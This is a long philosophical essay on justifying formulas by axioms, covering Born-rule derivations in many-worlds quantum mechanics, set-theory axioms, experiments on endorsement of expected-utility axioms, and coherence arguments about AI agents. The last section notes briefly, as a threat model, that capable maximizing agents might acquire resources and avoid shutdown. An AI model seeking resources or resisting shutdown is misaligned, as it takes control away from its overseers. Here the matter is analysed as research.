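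Wallace defends branching indifference mainly by arguing that branches have no definite number. Decoherence happens continuously, and the count depends on how finely we choose to distinguish large-scale states. Branching is also constant and beyond anyone's control, so nobody could act on a preference about it. He defends diachronic consistency in a similar way. If people split trillions of times per second and each split put them in conflict with their future selves, they could not carry out any plan.

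### What makes a proof circular

Critics who call a derivation of the Born rule circular mean that someone who doubted the rule would have no reason to grant one of the derivation's premises. They cannot mean that the premises together contain the conclusion, since that is true of every valid proof. To assess the criticism, we need to know what reasons there are for the premise and whether those reasons depend on the rule.

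In 2000 Howard Barnum and four colleagues criticized Deutsch's proof, arguing that any assumptions added to quantum mechanics to derive the Born rule must be probabilistic. Wallace replied in *Everettian Rationality* that the flaw they had found does not affect the proof under the many-worlds interpretation. Zhang's analysis of Deutsch's original version supports part of their criticism. Deutsch assumes that adding a fixed amount to every reward raises the value of a bet by that amount, which holds only if the weights the bettor gives the outcomes add up to 1, as probabilities do. Wallace's later proof does not start from this assumption.

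The philosophers David Albert and Huw Price argued against the claim that rationality requires the Born rule by describing other policies. In Albert's deliberately silly example, a person multiplies the weight of each branch by their body mass there, because there is more of them to care about. If two branches have equal weight, and the person has a mass of 90 kg in the one where they win and 60 kg in the one where they lose, they treat winning as 60% likely. Wallace replies that this policy violates diachronic consistency, because people who don't otherwise care about their weight would want their luckier future selves to overeat, though those selves would not want to.

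Price's example is more serious. If all my future selves will exist, perhaps I should treat them as a just ruler treats subjects, and not let one suffer for the benefit of the others. Wallace answers that an agent can include this concern in the utilities by making bad outcomes count for much more. Only an absolute refusal to let any future self suffer, however low its weight, violates the axioms, specifically continuity. Continuity is therefore a claim about values, as it is when it excludes strict priorities in ordinary decision theory, although Wallace defends it on the grounds that nobody can control acts with unlimited precision.

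Branching indifference is not circular in the sense defined above, because someone who had never heard of the Born rule could accept Wallace's reasons for it, which concern the vagueness and frequency of branching. But those reasons are not conclusive. If branches cannot be counted, a doubter might conclude that no policy is rational in such a universe. Wallace answers that at least one policy is rational, because the Born rule is available and satisfies all the axioms.

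Adlam and Barandes ask why anyone should obey the axioms. Normally we could say that rational people are more likely to succeed, but we can't say that until we have derived probabilities. Some branches also contain people who break every rule of good sense and always do well. Adlam and Barandes argue that symmetry can't supply the missing probabilities. We can infer from a dartboard's symmetry where a dart will probably land only if we know something about how people throw, and the many-worlds interpretation has nothing that corresponds to the thrower.

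This objection also counts against Adlam and Barandes's own reason for trusting symmetry in a single world, which is that it leads "with high probability" to accurate predictions. That reason assumes a notion of probability too. Wallace notes that single-world theories usually just postulate that our confidence in an outcome should match its objective chance. Many-worlds theorists could likewise postulate that confidence should match weight, but then they would no longer be deriving the Born rule.

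### Whether decoherence assumes the rule

Wallace's theorem assumes that branches already exist, and the charge of circularity is strongest against this assumption. Decoherence makes interference between branches very weak but never eliminates it. To treat the branches as separate worlds, we have to ignore the small terms that remain, usually on the grounds that a small squared amplitude means a low probability. Wojciech Zurek and David Baker objected that this reasoning assumes the Born rule. Kent (2009), in *One world versus many*, concluded that Wallace's argument produces the rule only because it assumes it. Other ways of defining the branches might then lead to other rules.

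In 2012 Wallace replied that squared amplitude is a natural measure of how much a state has changed, whether or not it is also a probability. He added that a structure that disappears when we alter the state slightly was only "a trick of the light". *Everett's Missing Postulate and the Born Rule* (2019) asks in response what justifies using this measure.

*Incoherent?* (Franklin 2023) offers evidence that doesn't involve probabilities. Saturn's moon Hyperion moves chaotically. Without decoherence, its quantum and classical orbits would differ radically in less than 20 years, but astronomers observe the classical one. Franklin argues that we can ignore the small terms because they have almost no effect on how the rest of the state develops. In *Decoherence and Probability*, Dawid and Thébault (2024) object that we can't conclude anything from a small number in the equations until the theory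 specifies its physical meaning, since it might only reflect how we chose to write the theory down.

I think Franklin's argument works for interference but does not extend to whole branches. The Schrödinger equation is linear, so a branch with a tiny amplitude evolves exactly as it would with a large one, and people in it would notice no difference. The fact that such a branch hardly affects others is no reason to think nothing important happens in it.

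Everett's argument for the Born rule relies on ignoring branches with tiny weights. Suppose someone makes 1,000 measurements, each with a weight of ⅔ for "up". Every possible sequence of results occurs in some branch. Fewer than one sequence in a trillion has a frequency of "up" within five percentage points of ⅔, because most have frequencies close to ½. But the sequences outside that range have a total weight of less than 0.001. If we could ignore the low-weight branches, almost every remaining observer would see the frequencies that the Born rule predicts.

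Mandolesi (2017), in *Everettian Decoherent Histories and Causal Histories*, argues that Wallace would not need decision theory if he could justify ignoring tiny amplitudes, because Everett's simpler argument would then work. This goes slightly too far, since ignoring weak interference doesn't require ignoring low-weight branches. But Adlam and Barandes describe branches in which the bets go wrong, for example because a bookmaker inexplicably fails to collect. An argument that breaking the Born rule guarantees a loss has to ignore these branches, and someone who doubted the rule would have no reason to ignore them.

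### Zurek's swaps

Zurek's derivation uses neither betting nor decoherence. Suppose a system is entangled with its environment, so that outcome 1 always accompanies environment state 1 and outcome 2 always accompanies environment state 2, with equal amplitudes. Let the outcomes have probabilities p₁ and p₂.

1. Swap the two outcomes by acting only on the system. This cannot affect the environment, so environment state 1 still has probability p₁. It now accompanies outcome 2, so outcome 2 has probability p₁.
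2. Swap the two environment states by acting only on the environment. This cannot affect the system, so outcome 2 still has probability p₁.
3. The combined state is now exactly what it was at the start, when outcome 2 had probability p₂. So p₁ = p₂.

Splitting then reduces unequal amplitudes to equal ones, as in Deutsch's proof. The symmetry is physical, which makes it more convincing than an appeal to ignorance about which outcome will occur. But the argument assumes that the system has probabilities and that they depend only on the quantum state. Someone who asks what probability means when every outcome occurs will not accept this.

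Zhang also finds a gap in the extension to weights that are not fractions. Zurek assumes additivity only for an event and its complement, which is too weak to guarantee that probabilities vary continuously with amplitudes. This gap matters less, because few people who accepted the rule for all fractions would expect a different rule for the weights in between.

Zhang concludes that five well-known derivations, by Gleason, Busch, Deutsch, Zurek and James Hartle, either rely on additivity or have problems without it. Hartle's derivation uses frequencies in an infinite series of measurements. According to Zhang, it gives inconsistent results for random mixtures of states unless we add an additivity axiom.

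### Deriving measurement itself

In *The measurement postulates of quantum mechanics are operationally redundant* (2018; journal version 2019), Masanes, Galley and Müller start from a much larger class of candidates. They assume the non-measurement postulates of quantum mechanics, and that finitely many numbers are enough to describe any random mixture of states in a finite-dimensional space. They don't assume that outcomes correspond to perpendicular directions, or that any particular interpretation is correct. They derive which measurements are possible, the Born rule, and how a measurement changes the state.

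The added assumption is stronger than it looks because it excludes the fourth-power rule, under which no finite list of numbers describes every mixture of two-dimensional states. Under the Born rule, three numbers describe any such mixture, and no measurement can distinguish an equal mixture of states at 0° and 90° from an equal mixture of states at 0°, 60° and 120°. Under the fourth-power rule, the outcome at 0° has a probability of 0.5 for the first mixture and 0.4 for the second.

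In 2023 Adrian Kent disputed the result, arguing that the measurement postulates are not redundant. In their reply, *Response to "The measurement postulates of quantum mechanics are not redundant"* (2023), the three accepted that the finiteness assumption does not follow from their general framework for describing experiments, and left open whether, without it, a different measurement rule could satisfy all the other conditions. *Contradictions or Curiosities?* (2024) continues the debate over Kent's critique. The finiteness assumption is not circular, since someone could want mixtures to have finite descriptions without having any view about squared amplitudes, but wanting this is not evidence that they do.

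*Born's Rule from Reversible Evolution and Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) instead derives the rule from the assumptions that amplitudes evolve reversibly and linearly and that measurements leave permanent records. It also reports that derivations of the rule generally need assumptions beyond the standard dynamics.

*Causal Consistency Selects the Born Rule* (2025) instead uses the principle that signals cannot travel faster than light, within a framework that includes both classical and quantum theories. If two people share an entangled pair of particles, one can choose which of the two mixtures above the other receives by choosing what to measure. Under the Born rule the receiver cannot tell the difference, but under the fourth-power rule the frequencies of 0.5 and 0.4 would reveal the choice immediately, at any distance. A doubter has good reason to accept this premise, because the evidence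 for it includes relativity, which does not depend on the Born rule. But the argument still assumes that measurements have probabilities, so it can explain why the rule uses squares without explaining what probability means in many worlds.

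## Whether axioms are justified by themselves or by their consequences

The charge of circularity against derivations of the Born rule assumes that people need reasons for a premise before they see what follows from it. Mathematicians do not always meet that standard. In set theory, which supplies the usual axioms for the rest of mathematics, an axiom can be justified intrinsically, because the concept of a set seems to require it, or extrinsically, because it has good consequences, such as settling open questions or implying things that mathematicians already believe.

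### Two axioms of set theory

The axiom of extensionality is that sets with the same members are the same set. Its justification is intrinsic, because someone who denied it would seem to be talking about something other than sets. A committee and a choir, by contrast, can have the same members and still be two groups.

Projective determinacy is an axiom about infinite games. Two players take turns choosing whole numbers forever, and the first player wins if the resulting sequence belongs to a set fixed in advance. The axiom states that one of the players has a winning strategy whenever this set is projective, meaning that we can build it from simple sets by repeatedly taking complements and projections (shadows). The concept of a set does not make this obvious. Many set theorists accept the axiom because it answers questions that the standard axioms leave open. For example, it implies that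 every projective set of real numbers is measurable. In the 1980s Donald Martin and John Steel proved that it follows from axioms asserting the existence of certain very large infinite sets, which gave set theorists another reason to accept it.

Bertrand Russell described this kind of reasoning in 1907 as the regressive method. The logical premises of arithmetic are less obvious than 2 + 2 = 4, and Russell held that we believe them because we can derive such truths from them, much as a physicist believes a law because it predicts observations. Kurt Gödel argued in 1947 that an axiom could have so many verifiable consequences that mathematicians would have to accept it as they would a well-established physical theory, even if it had no intrinsic necessity. In a 1964 revision, Gödel also defended intrinsic justification, writing that the axioms of set theory "force themselves upon us as being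 true". The philosopher Penelope Maddy, who surveyed both kinds of justification in 1988, later argued that axioms are actually justified by their consequences.

Shannon's view that the implications of entropy justify it is extrinsic in the same sense.

### How much an axiom can add

Extrinsic justification causes a problem when someone cites a uniqueness theorem as evidence, because the formula is itself one of the axioms' consequences.

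If a list of axioms entails a formula F, then F is true whenever all the axioms are, so F is at least as probable as the axioms all being true. For four independent axioms, each with a probability of 0.9, this lower bound is only 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If the axioms are not independent, the bound can be anything from 0.6, when at most one axiom can be false, to 0.9, when they are either all true or all false.

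F can be more probable than the list of axioms if the axioms require more than F does. For example, Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, but Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) point out that besides intuitive axioms about preference, Savage used technical "richness" axioms that require a continuum of events. An agent can maximize expected utility when betting on a single die, so one can doubt these axioms without doubting expected utility. But if F satisfies every axiom on the list, as Shannon entropy does, F and the list are equally probable within the candidate class.

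Evidence for F is then also evidence for the axioms. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of the four independent axioms, and the source-coding theorem raises their confidence in F from 0.66 to 0.95. If the theorem bears on the axioms only through F, the probability of each axiom rises to about 0.985. This is legitimate extrinsic support for the axioms, but citing their higher probability as a further reason to believe F would count the source-coding theorem twice.

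An axiom that someone accepts only because it yields F adds nothing to the case for F. Suppose three axioms with independent support leave four equally plausible formulas, and someone adds a fourth axiom because it selects F. Even if the proof is valid, the fourth axiom is only as credible as the choice of F from the four, which has a 1 in 4 chance of being right. If the other three axioms each have a probability of 0.9 and are independent of each other, F has a probability of about 0.18.

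Such a theorem can still narrow a dispute. Furuichi's theorem about Tsallis entropy gives no reason to prefer that entropy to Shannon's, but it reduces the disagreement to how much weight the second stage of a choice should have. Someone with a physical reason for a particular weight would have a reason to use the corresponding formula.

### Recognizing fitted axioms

Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019), in *What are axiomatizations good for?*, give an extreme example of an axiom that raises suspicion, which is vNM independence restricted to lotteries whose prizes are all prime numbers of dollars. The restricted axiom is logically weaker, so it cannot be less probable than the original, but it is much less convincing. Readers expect a theorist to state the simplest version that works, so they suspect that the general version failed and that the restricted one will too. A restriction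 to lotteries without probabilities below 10% looks better, because experiments have shown that people have trouble understanding small probabilities.

An unexplained number or exception in an axiom is a warning sign. One example is the limit of 2n + 2 coalitions in the axioms for ESENSC, a rival to the Shapley value.

Another test is whether people who doubt the formula find the axiom convincing. Expected utility passed this test around 1950. As Gilboa and colleagues recount, leading economists including Paul Samuelson, Jacob Marschak and Harry Markowitz at first saw no reason to give expected utility a special status. Arguments from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, many in Savage's letters, changed their minds. They can hardly have accepted the axioms because of a formula they did not yet favor.

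The order of discovery is weaker evidence. Daniel Bernoulli proposed expected utility in 1738, two centuries before von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The theorem that derives entropy from subadditivity came 26 years after Shannon's, but its axioms are more convincing than his. An author who presents the axioms first may also have tried and discarded other lists in private. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky write that axioms are "not God-given" and that a mathematician chooses them partly with the real world in mind. Someone who already wants a particular formula has a motive to adjust the axioms until they yield it. The order therefore has some relevance, but anyone can assess the reasons for an axiom without knowing when its author thought of it.

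### Savage's change of mind

In 1952 Allais presented his gambles to Savage, who chose gamble 1 over 2 and gamble 4 over 3, and so violated the independence principle of his own theory. Savage later laid the gambles out as numbered tickets, saw that the two pairs differ only in what tickets 12–100 pay, and switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3. He wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error".

Savage had accepted a principle and made two choices that conflicted with it. To be consistent, he had to give up either the principle or the choices, but he could have given up either. Allais kept the choices and rejected the principle. Similarly, anyone who finds a uniqueness theorem's axioms plausible but its formula implausible can reject an axiom instead of accepting the formula.

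Savage kept the sure-thing principle for an intrinsic reason, which he illustrated with a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before an election. If the businessman would buy it knowing that the Republican would win, and would also buy it knowing that the Democrat would win, he should buy it now. According to Baccelli and Hartmann, in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Savage used the principle only as an informal motivation for two formal axioms, each of which strengthens a more basic dominance condition in a different direction.

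Someone can consistently agree with Savage about the businessman and still reject his verdict on the Allais choices. The businessman already has a preference under each election result, whereas the Allais dispute is about whether a preference concerning tickets 1–11 may depend on what the other tickets pay.

### Whether other people change their minds

Savage had a theory to defend, so his reaction is weak evidence of how other people would react. *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates* (MacCrimmon, 1968) reports an early experiment in which people faced problems designed to make them violate the axioms, discussed their violations with the experimenter, and could then change their choices. Participants generally wanted to correct intransitive choices, but they may have felt pressure to agree with an expert.

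In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people written arguments against the choices they had made. Those who had violated independence read an argument like Savage's, and those who had obeyed it read one like Allais's. Violating independence was still the most common pattern afterwards, though the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical.

A later repetition paid its 147 participants according to their choices. Sixty violated the axiom before reading the arguments, and 61 did afterwards. Of the 60 initial violators, 32 switched to obeying the axiom, while 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it switched to violating it. Of the 61 final violations, 50 followed Allais's pattern, although the two possible patterns had been about equally common at first. Savage's argument seems to have persuaded people most when their violations had no rationale.

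Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly students, about the axioms directly. Participants saw rules drawn as diagrams, with colored circles standing for unknown lotteries. The rules included six axioms and the reverse of each. The reverse of transitivity, for example, was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C gets C rather than A. For each rule, participants could have it determine a later choice or make that choice themselves. They then chose between actual lotteries. Whenever their choices conflicted with a rule they had selected, they could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or do nothing.

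On average, about 85% of participants selected each axiom, and about 10% selected each reversed version. The table shows what happened when people violated five of the axioms they had selected. Irrelevant alternatives, a one-person version of Nash's axiom, requires that an option chosen from three still be chosen when one of the others is removed. Stochastic dominance requires choosing a lottery that offers a better chance of exceeding every amount. Branch independence, the part of vNM independence that the Allais choices violate, requires that changing a payoff shared by two lotteries not affect the choice between them.

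| Axiom | Selected the rule | Changed choices to match | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| vNM independence | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Across all six axioms, participants changed their choices in 47% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes by people's own standards, though they caution against generalizing.

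For vNM independence, this conclusion is doubtful. In an online follow-up with 500 people, when participants' choices conflicted with a rule they had selected, they changed the choices to match it in 31% of cases, whether the rule was independence or its reverse. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed both experiments, accounting for each person having made many choices. They found that people corrected violations of an axiom more often than violations of its reverse only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. Their own experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, with correction rates of 21% for the axiom and 7% for its reverse.

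People who kept violating independence may not have considered and rejected it. Stochastic dominance was the most popular rule, but participants left even more of its conflicts unresolved than of independence's. Both rules involve comparing combinations of probabilities, so some people may not have understood why their choices broke them. Fatigue probably contributed too. In a version of the experiment where making one's own choice cost $1, participants left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved but 65% of their last ones.

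Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that absurd reversed rules had made the real axioms look better. They omitted these rules, called the axioms "choice assistants", and let all participants revise their choices, whether or not there was a conflict. They also picked lotteries that gave people a possible reason to violate the axioms. For example, one lottery stochastically dominated the other, but it paid nothing on 20 of 100 tickets where the other paid €30. Someone who wanted to avoid regret might deliberately turn it down.

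Only 40% of Herweg and colleagues' 237 participants selected branch independence, compared with 82% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and selected the axiom in the end, and as intentional if the person kept violating the axiom and ultimately declined it. About 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional. This probably overstates how many people rejected the axioms, because someone can decline a choice assistant just to keep control of the decision. But the results do show that people who have a reason for violating an axiom don't always regard the violation as an error.

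### What endorsement shows

Participants in these experiments selected the rules without seeing the expected utility formula, so they cannot have approved of the rules out of a wish to save the formula. Their approval is some evidence that independence is appealing in itself.

Approval of the axiom is much weaker evidence that rational choice requires independence. The two groups of participants approved branch independence at different rates, which suggests that much depends on presentation, although the groups also came from different countries. Approval can also reflect confusion. In Bayle and colleagues' online experiment, 78% of participants selected the irrelevant alternatives axiom, but 51% selected its reverse.

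Whether better experiments could settle the matter depends on what rationality is. Gilboa and colleagues call behavior rational for a person if that person would not want to change it after seeing it analyzed. By this standard, independence can be a requirement of rationality for Savage but not for Allais. Someone who thinks independence binds everyone can fairly reply that reasoning can be fallacious even when it is popular. But they then can't cite popular approval as proof of the axiom, and need some other argument that violating it is irrational.

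### Where axioms are most useful

If a theorem proves that a list of axioms is equivalent to a formula, the two fit any data equally well. As Gilboa and colleagues put it, if 78% of people act consistently with utility maximization, then 78% act consistently with the axioms equivalent to it. Axioms might therefore seem useless to economists who only want to predict behavior.

Their answer is that axioms are a form of honest rhetoric, meaning arguments that really convince people and that those people might use themselves. Nobody sees all the consequences of a formula at once, and restating it as axioms can reveal what it assumes. They think this is most valuable when data cannot decide between theories, for one of three reasons:

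- The theories are still undeveloped, as in the debate over expected utility around 1950.
- Every available theory has failed some tests, and economists have to choose the least wrong one for their purpose.
- The theory is impractical to test, for example because it concerns traders under stress with very large sums at stake.

They also expect axioms to be more useful for general frameworks than for specific theories, and for rational than for irrational behavior. People make mistakes in logic, but an axiom that people always draw the opposite of the correct conclusion would convince nobody. Predicting their mistakes requires details that axioms usually leave out, such as their education and how much time they have.

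Rhetoric can mislead even when it is honest. In one of their examples, an economist defends utility maximization by saying that it essentially assumes only that choices are transitive. This corrects the impression that people must consciously calculate utilities, but it makes the theory sound less demanding than it is. The theorem also requires completeness, and the axioms together restrict choices exactly as much as the formula does.

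The history of prospect theory is better evidence for the value of axioms. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it as a theory of how people actually choose between lotteries with at most two outcomes besides no change. It predicted choices well without a complete set of axioms. Economists then needed a version for lotteries with more outcomes, where experiments become too noisy to be reliable. The obvious extension replaces each probability p with a weight f(p) and adds up the weighted values. Peter Fishburn showed in 1978 that this formula violates stochastic dominance unless the weights are proportional to the probabilities, in which case it reduces to expected utility.

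For example, suppose a probability of ½ has a weight of 0.45, certainty has a weight of 1, and value is proportional to money. A coin toss between $99 and $100 is then worth 0.45 × 99 + 0.45 × 100 = 89.55, less than a sure $98, even though the toss always pays more than $98. A rank-dependent formula gives 99 + 0.45 × 1 = 99.45, and Tversky and Kahneman adopted rank-dependent weighting in 1992. Stochastic dominance was a good reason to change the formula because economists had accepted it long before anyone needed it to choose between the two formulas.

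## Coherence arguments about AI agents

People's approval of the axioms of expected utility is weak evidence about AI systems, which might not share it. Coherence arguments offer another reason to expect capable AI agents to obey the axioms: an agent that breaks them loses things it wants. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued this in 2007, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a well-known version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

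A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument has two premises:

1. An agent that does not act like an expected utility maximizer will sometimes follow a dominated strategy.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will not.

It follows that a sufficiently capable agent acts like an expected utility maximizer. Yudkowsky needs only a weaker second premise, that a powerful AI might still waste resources but in ways too subtle for people to notice. To us, it would then look like a maximizer. Many AI safety researchers worry about this conclusion because acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal.

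Yudkowsky's simplest example is someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Holding a mushroom slice, this person pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then accepts a free swap for onion and another for mushroom. They end up with the slice they started with and one penny less.

A Dutch book does the same to someone with inconsistent beliefs, using a set of bets that loses them money whatever happens. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.6, wind a probability of 0.7 if it rains, and rain with wind a probability of 0.2 instead of the 0.42 implied by the first two. For each probability, they will buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if the event happens, at a price of that many dollars. A trader sells them ten tickets on rain and ten on wind if it rains, refunding the second ten if it stays dry, and buys ten from them on rain with wind. The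 trader gains $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, with or without wind.

### What the theorems assume

Yudkowsky presents these examples as informal illustrations and refers readers to theorems for the real proofs. The *Coherence theorems* entry on the explanatory website Arbital lists four results, and other writers add Savage's theorem.

| Result | What it assumes | What follows | Does it mention losses? |
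| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | known probabilities and the four axioms | preferences fit expected utility | no |
| Savage | complete and transitive preferences, with further axioms | preferences fit some probabilities and utilities | no |
| Cox | one number for each degree of belief, with further axioms | beliefs follow the laws of probability | no |
| Dutch books | the same price for buying and selling a bet | prices follow the laws of probability | yes |
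| Complete class theorem | a utility for every outcome | undominated policies fit some probabilities | yes |

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to the first premise. Suppose an agent must choose a policy without knowing whether it will rain. The first policy has a utility of 4 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, the second has the reverse, and the third has 1 either way. Tossing a coin between the first two gives an expected utility of 2 whether or not it rains, so the third policy is dominated. The third is also never the best choice, because whatever the probability of rain, one of the first two has an expected utility of at least 2. Wald's theorem generalizes this to any finite set of policies and possible states of the world, showing that the undominated policies are exactly those that are best for some assignment of positive probabilities to the states. The theorem derives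 the probabilities, but it assumes the utilities and the rule that a coin toss between 4 and 0 is worth 2.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that none of these results establishes the first premise. Three of them do not involve losses. Dutch books constrain beliefs but not preferences, and the complete class theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. An agent with incomplete preferences is not an expected utility maximizer, and none of these theorems shows that it must follow a dominated strategy.

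Yudkowsky argues that expected utility has special standing because many theorems support it and no rival has comparable support. But every result in the table assumes some form of completeness. Even the Dutch book argument assumes someone who will both buy and sell a bet at a single price. A person who buys tickets on rain only at 50 cents or less, and sells them only at 70 cents or more, has no single probability for rain, yet no set of bets on rain at those prices guarantees a loss. The number of theorems is therefore not evidence for completeness, just as the many derivations of the Shapley value are not evidence for efficiency, which they all assume.

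### Trading across a gap

An agent who can't rank a military career against the priesthood has a preferential gap between them. Unlike indifference, a preferential gap can remain when one option is slightly improved. Let A be the military career, A+ the same career with a slightly higher salary, and B the priesthood. The agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them.

Suppose the agent has A+. Someone offers B in exchange, and the agent may accept, since it doesn't prefer A+ to B. Then someone offers A in exchange for B, and the agent may accept again. If it accepts both trades, it ends up with A, although it could have kept A+.

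This resembles the pizza example, except that the pizza eater prefers to make every swap, while this agent has no preference for making either swap. Thornley describes a policy that prevents the loss, under which the agent never takes an option worse than one it has already passed up. After giving up A+, the agent therefore refuses A and keeps B.

The policy never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. Suppose it can keep X or give it up for a later choice between Y and Z. It gives up X only if at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the policy requires it to choose Z. This would go against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would have kept X.

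Omohundro's argument treats preferences without cycles as a complete ranking, so it leaves out agents with incomplete preferences. The problem also affects the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

Under Thornley's policy, an agent with B accepts or refuses A depending on what it gave up earlier. This lets the agent avoid the loss without changing its preferences. If one objects that a rational choice depends only on the options still available, then the case for completeness rests on that principle.

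### A better argument for completeness

A commenter on Thornley's post replied that Yudkowsky had used "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result showing that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behavior is consistent in some way. Thornley answered that the premise must still be true and strong enough to support the conclusion. That seems right, because a broader definition doesn't show that the premise meets either condition.

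Another reply is that the main argument for expected utility is the complete class theorem, not the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Yudkowsky holds this view, though he says he doesn't know how to reduce the complete class theorem to a simple demonstration. That theorem assumes utilities, so it can't establish completeness by itself. But similar reasoning about whole policies gives a stronger argument against gaps in preferences than the two swaps do.

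Suppose a coin toss decides which choice the agent will face. On heads it must choose between A and B, and on tails between A+ and B. Choosing A on heads and B on tails violates none of its preferences, and gives an even chance of A or B. Choosing B on heads and A+ on tails gives an even chance of B or A+. The second plan is better by vNM independence, since its lottery has A+ in place of A and is otherwise the same.

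Thornley's policy does not prevent this loss, because the agent makes only one choice and has not turned down any option beforehand. To avoid the loss, the agent has to coordinate its choices before the coin lands. Each of the three other plans fits some complete ranking. For example, choosing B on heads and A+ on tails fits a ranking with B between A and A+.

An agent that plans far enough ahead will therefore act, within its plan, as if its preferences were complete. This is a reason to expect capable agents to resemble maximizers. But the agent's preferences do not determine which complete ranking it will follow, and it could follow a different one in a separate problem it had not planned for.

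### A theorem about final states

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) proves a result that involves no trades or adversaries. In its model, an agent moves through a series of states, the result of each action is certain, and only the final state has value. The paper shows that some policies are optimal only if the agent values all final states equally.

In one example, an agent can reach every state from every other but always stays where it is. For this policy to be optimal, the agent's starting state must be at least as good as all the others. The same is true of every possible starting state, so all the states must be equally good.

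The general proof uses pairs of final states where, when both are available, the agent sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other. An optimal policy can do this only if the two states are equally valuable. If chains of such pairs connect all the final states, those states must all have the same value. The result holds approximately for nearly optimal policies.

An agent with the career preferences above might have one choice left and keep what it has unless it prefers the alternative. It keeps A when offered B, and B when offered A, so the theorem requires A and B to have equal value. It also keeps either B or A+ when offered the other, so all three must have equal value, even though the agent prefers A+ to A.

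The theorem does not answer Thornley, because giving every final state a number already assumes completeness. Wentworth and Lorell say that coherence is about revealed preferences, the ones an agent's choices display. On this view, an agent that keeps A when offered B and keeps B when offered A must be indifferent between them. The coin-toss example is a better objection to such choices because it shows what the agent loses.

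Wentworth and Lorell point out that the proof also requires the agent to know which state it is in, and that a better theorem would derive the agent's probabilities as well as its values.

### Independence and plans made in advance

Yudkowsky also describes a money pump for a version of the Allais choices. Suppose someone prefers a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A coin toss decides whether they play a game or get nothing. A switch sets the game's prize to either a sure $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million, and it starts on the sure $1 million.

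Before the toss, one setting gives a 50% chance of $1 million and the other gives a 45% chance of $5 million, so the person pays a penny to flip the switch to the second. If the coin then lands in their favor, they prefer the sure million and pay another penny to flip it back.

They could avoid the second payment by sticking to their plan. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that independence follows if an agent always carries out its plans and each choice depends only on what is still possible. Edward McClennen defended keeping the first condition and rejecting the second in 1990, under the name resolute choice. This is harder to accept than Thornley's policy for gaps, which never makes an agent act against its preferences, because a resolute agent must turn down a sure million that it would rather take.

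Some decision theorists nevertheless think ideal agents should stick to plans in this way. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks for $50, and on tails it pays $1 million, but only to people who would have paid the $50 on heads. Being someone who pays is clearly worthwhile before the toss, but once the coin lands heads, paying only loses $50. An updateless agent still pays, because it chooses the best overall policy in advance and doesn't reconsider after learning how the coin landed.

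The money pump doesn't work on an updateless agent, since the agent never reconsiders the switch after the toss. This removes one argument for independence, but it doesn't show that updateless agents violate the axiom. The predictor example is consistent with independence, even though paying $50 is worse by itself and better when combined with the tails case. The tails case pays $1 million only to people who would pay the $50, so the two policies are not being mixed with the same third lottery. An updateless agent can still rank whole policies by expected utility, but it needs a reason other than the money pump to do so.

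### What counts as an outcome

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that requiring an agent to act like an expected utility maximizer does not restrict its behavior. For any agent, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent would do after each possible history and 0 to everything else. The agent then maximizes utility, even if it is a robot that only twitches. If all behavior fits some utility function, fitting one cannot imply that an agent pursues goals, seeks resources or resists shutdown.

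The objection depends on which utility functions are allowed. If utilities can depend on every detail of an agent's history, the theory excludes no behavior. It does exclude some when the outcomes are fixed in advance. For example, flying to Paris and back wastes money for someone who cares only about where they end up, but not for someone who wanted to visit Paris.

In their toy theorem, Wentworth and Lorell assign no value to earlier states or actions. They note that if they had allowed arbitrary rewards along the way, every policy would be optimal for some nontrivial rewards. They conclude that coherence concerns whether an agent maximizes utility over something specific, and that it becomes informative when an agent acts now to influence a distant result.

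Yudkowsky's example of a hospital administrator also fixes the outcome that matters, the number of lives saved with a given budget. Suppose the administrator pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one life but refuses to pay $100,000 for a dialysis machine that would save three. Buying the machine instead of the transplant would save two more lives and leave $900,000. If no such change is possible, the administrator's choices fit a single price per life, apart from complications with options too large for the budget. This is a small operational result, because the consistent price follows from a practical aim rather than from axioms about preference. The result does not hold in this form if the administrator cares about which patients survive.

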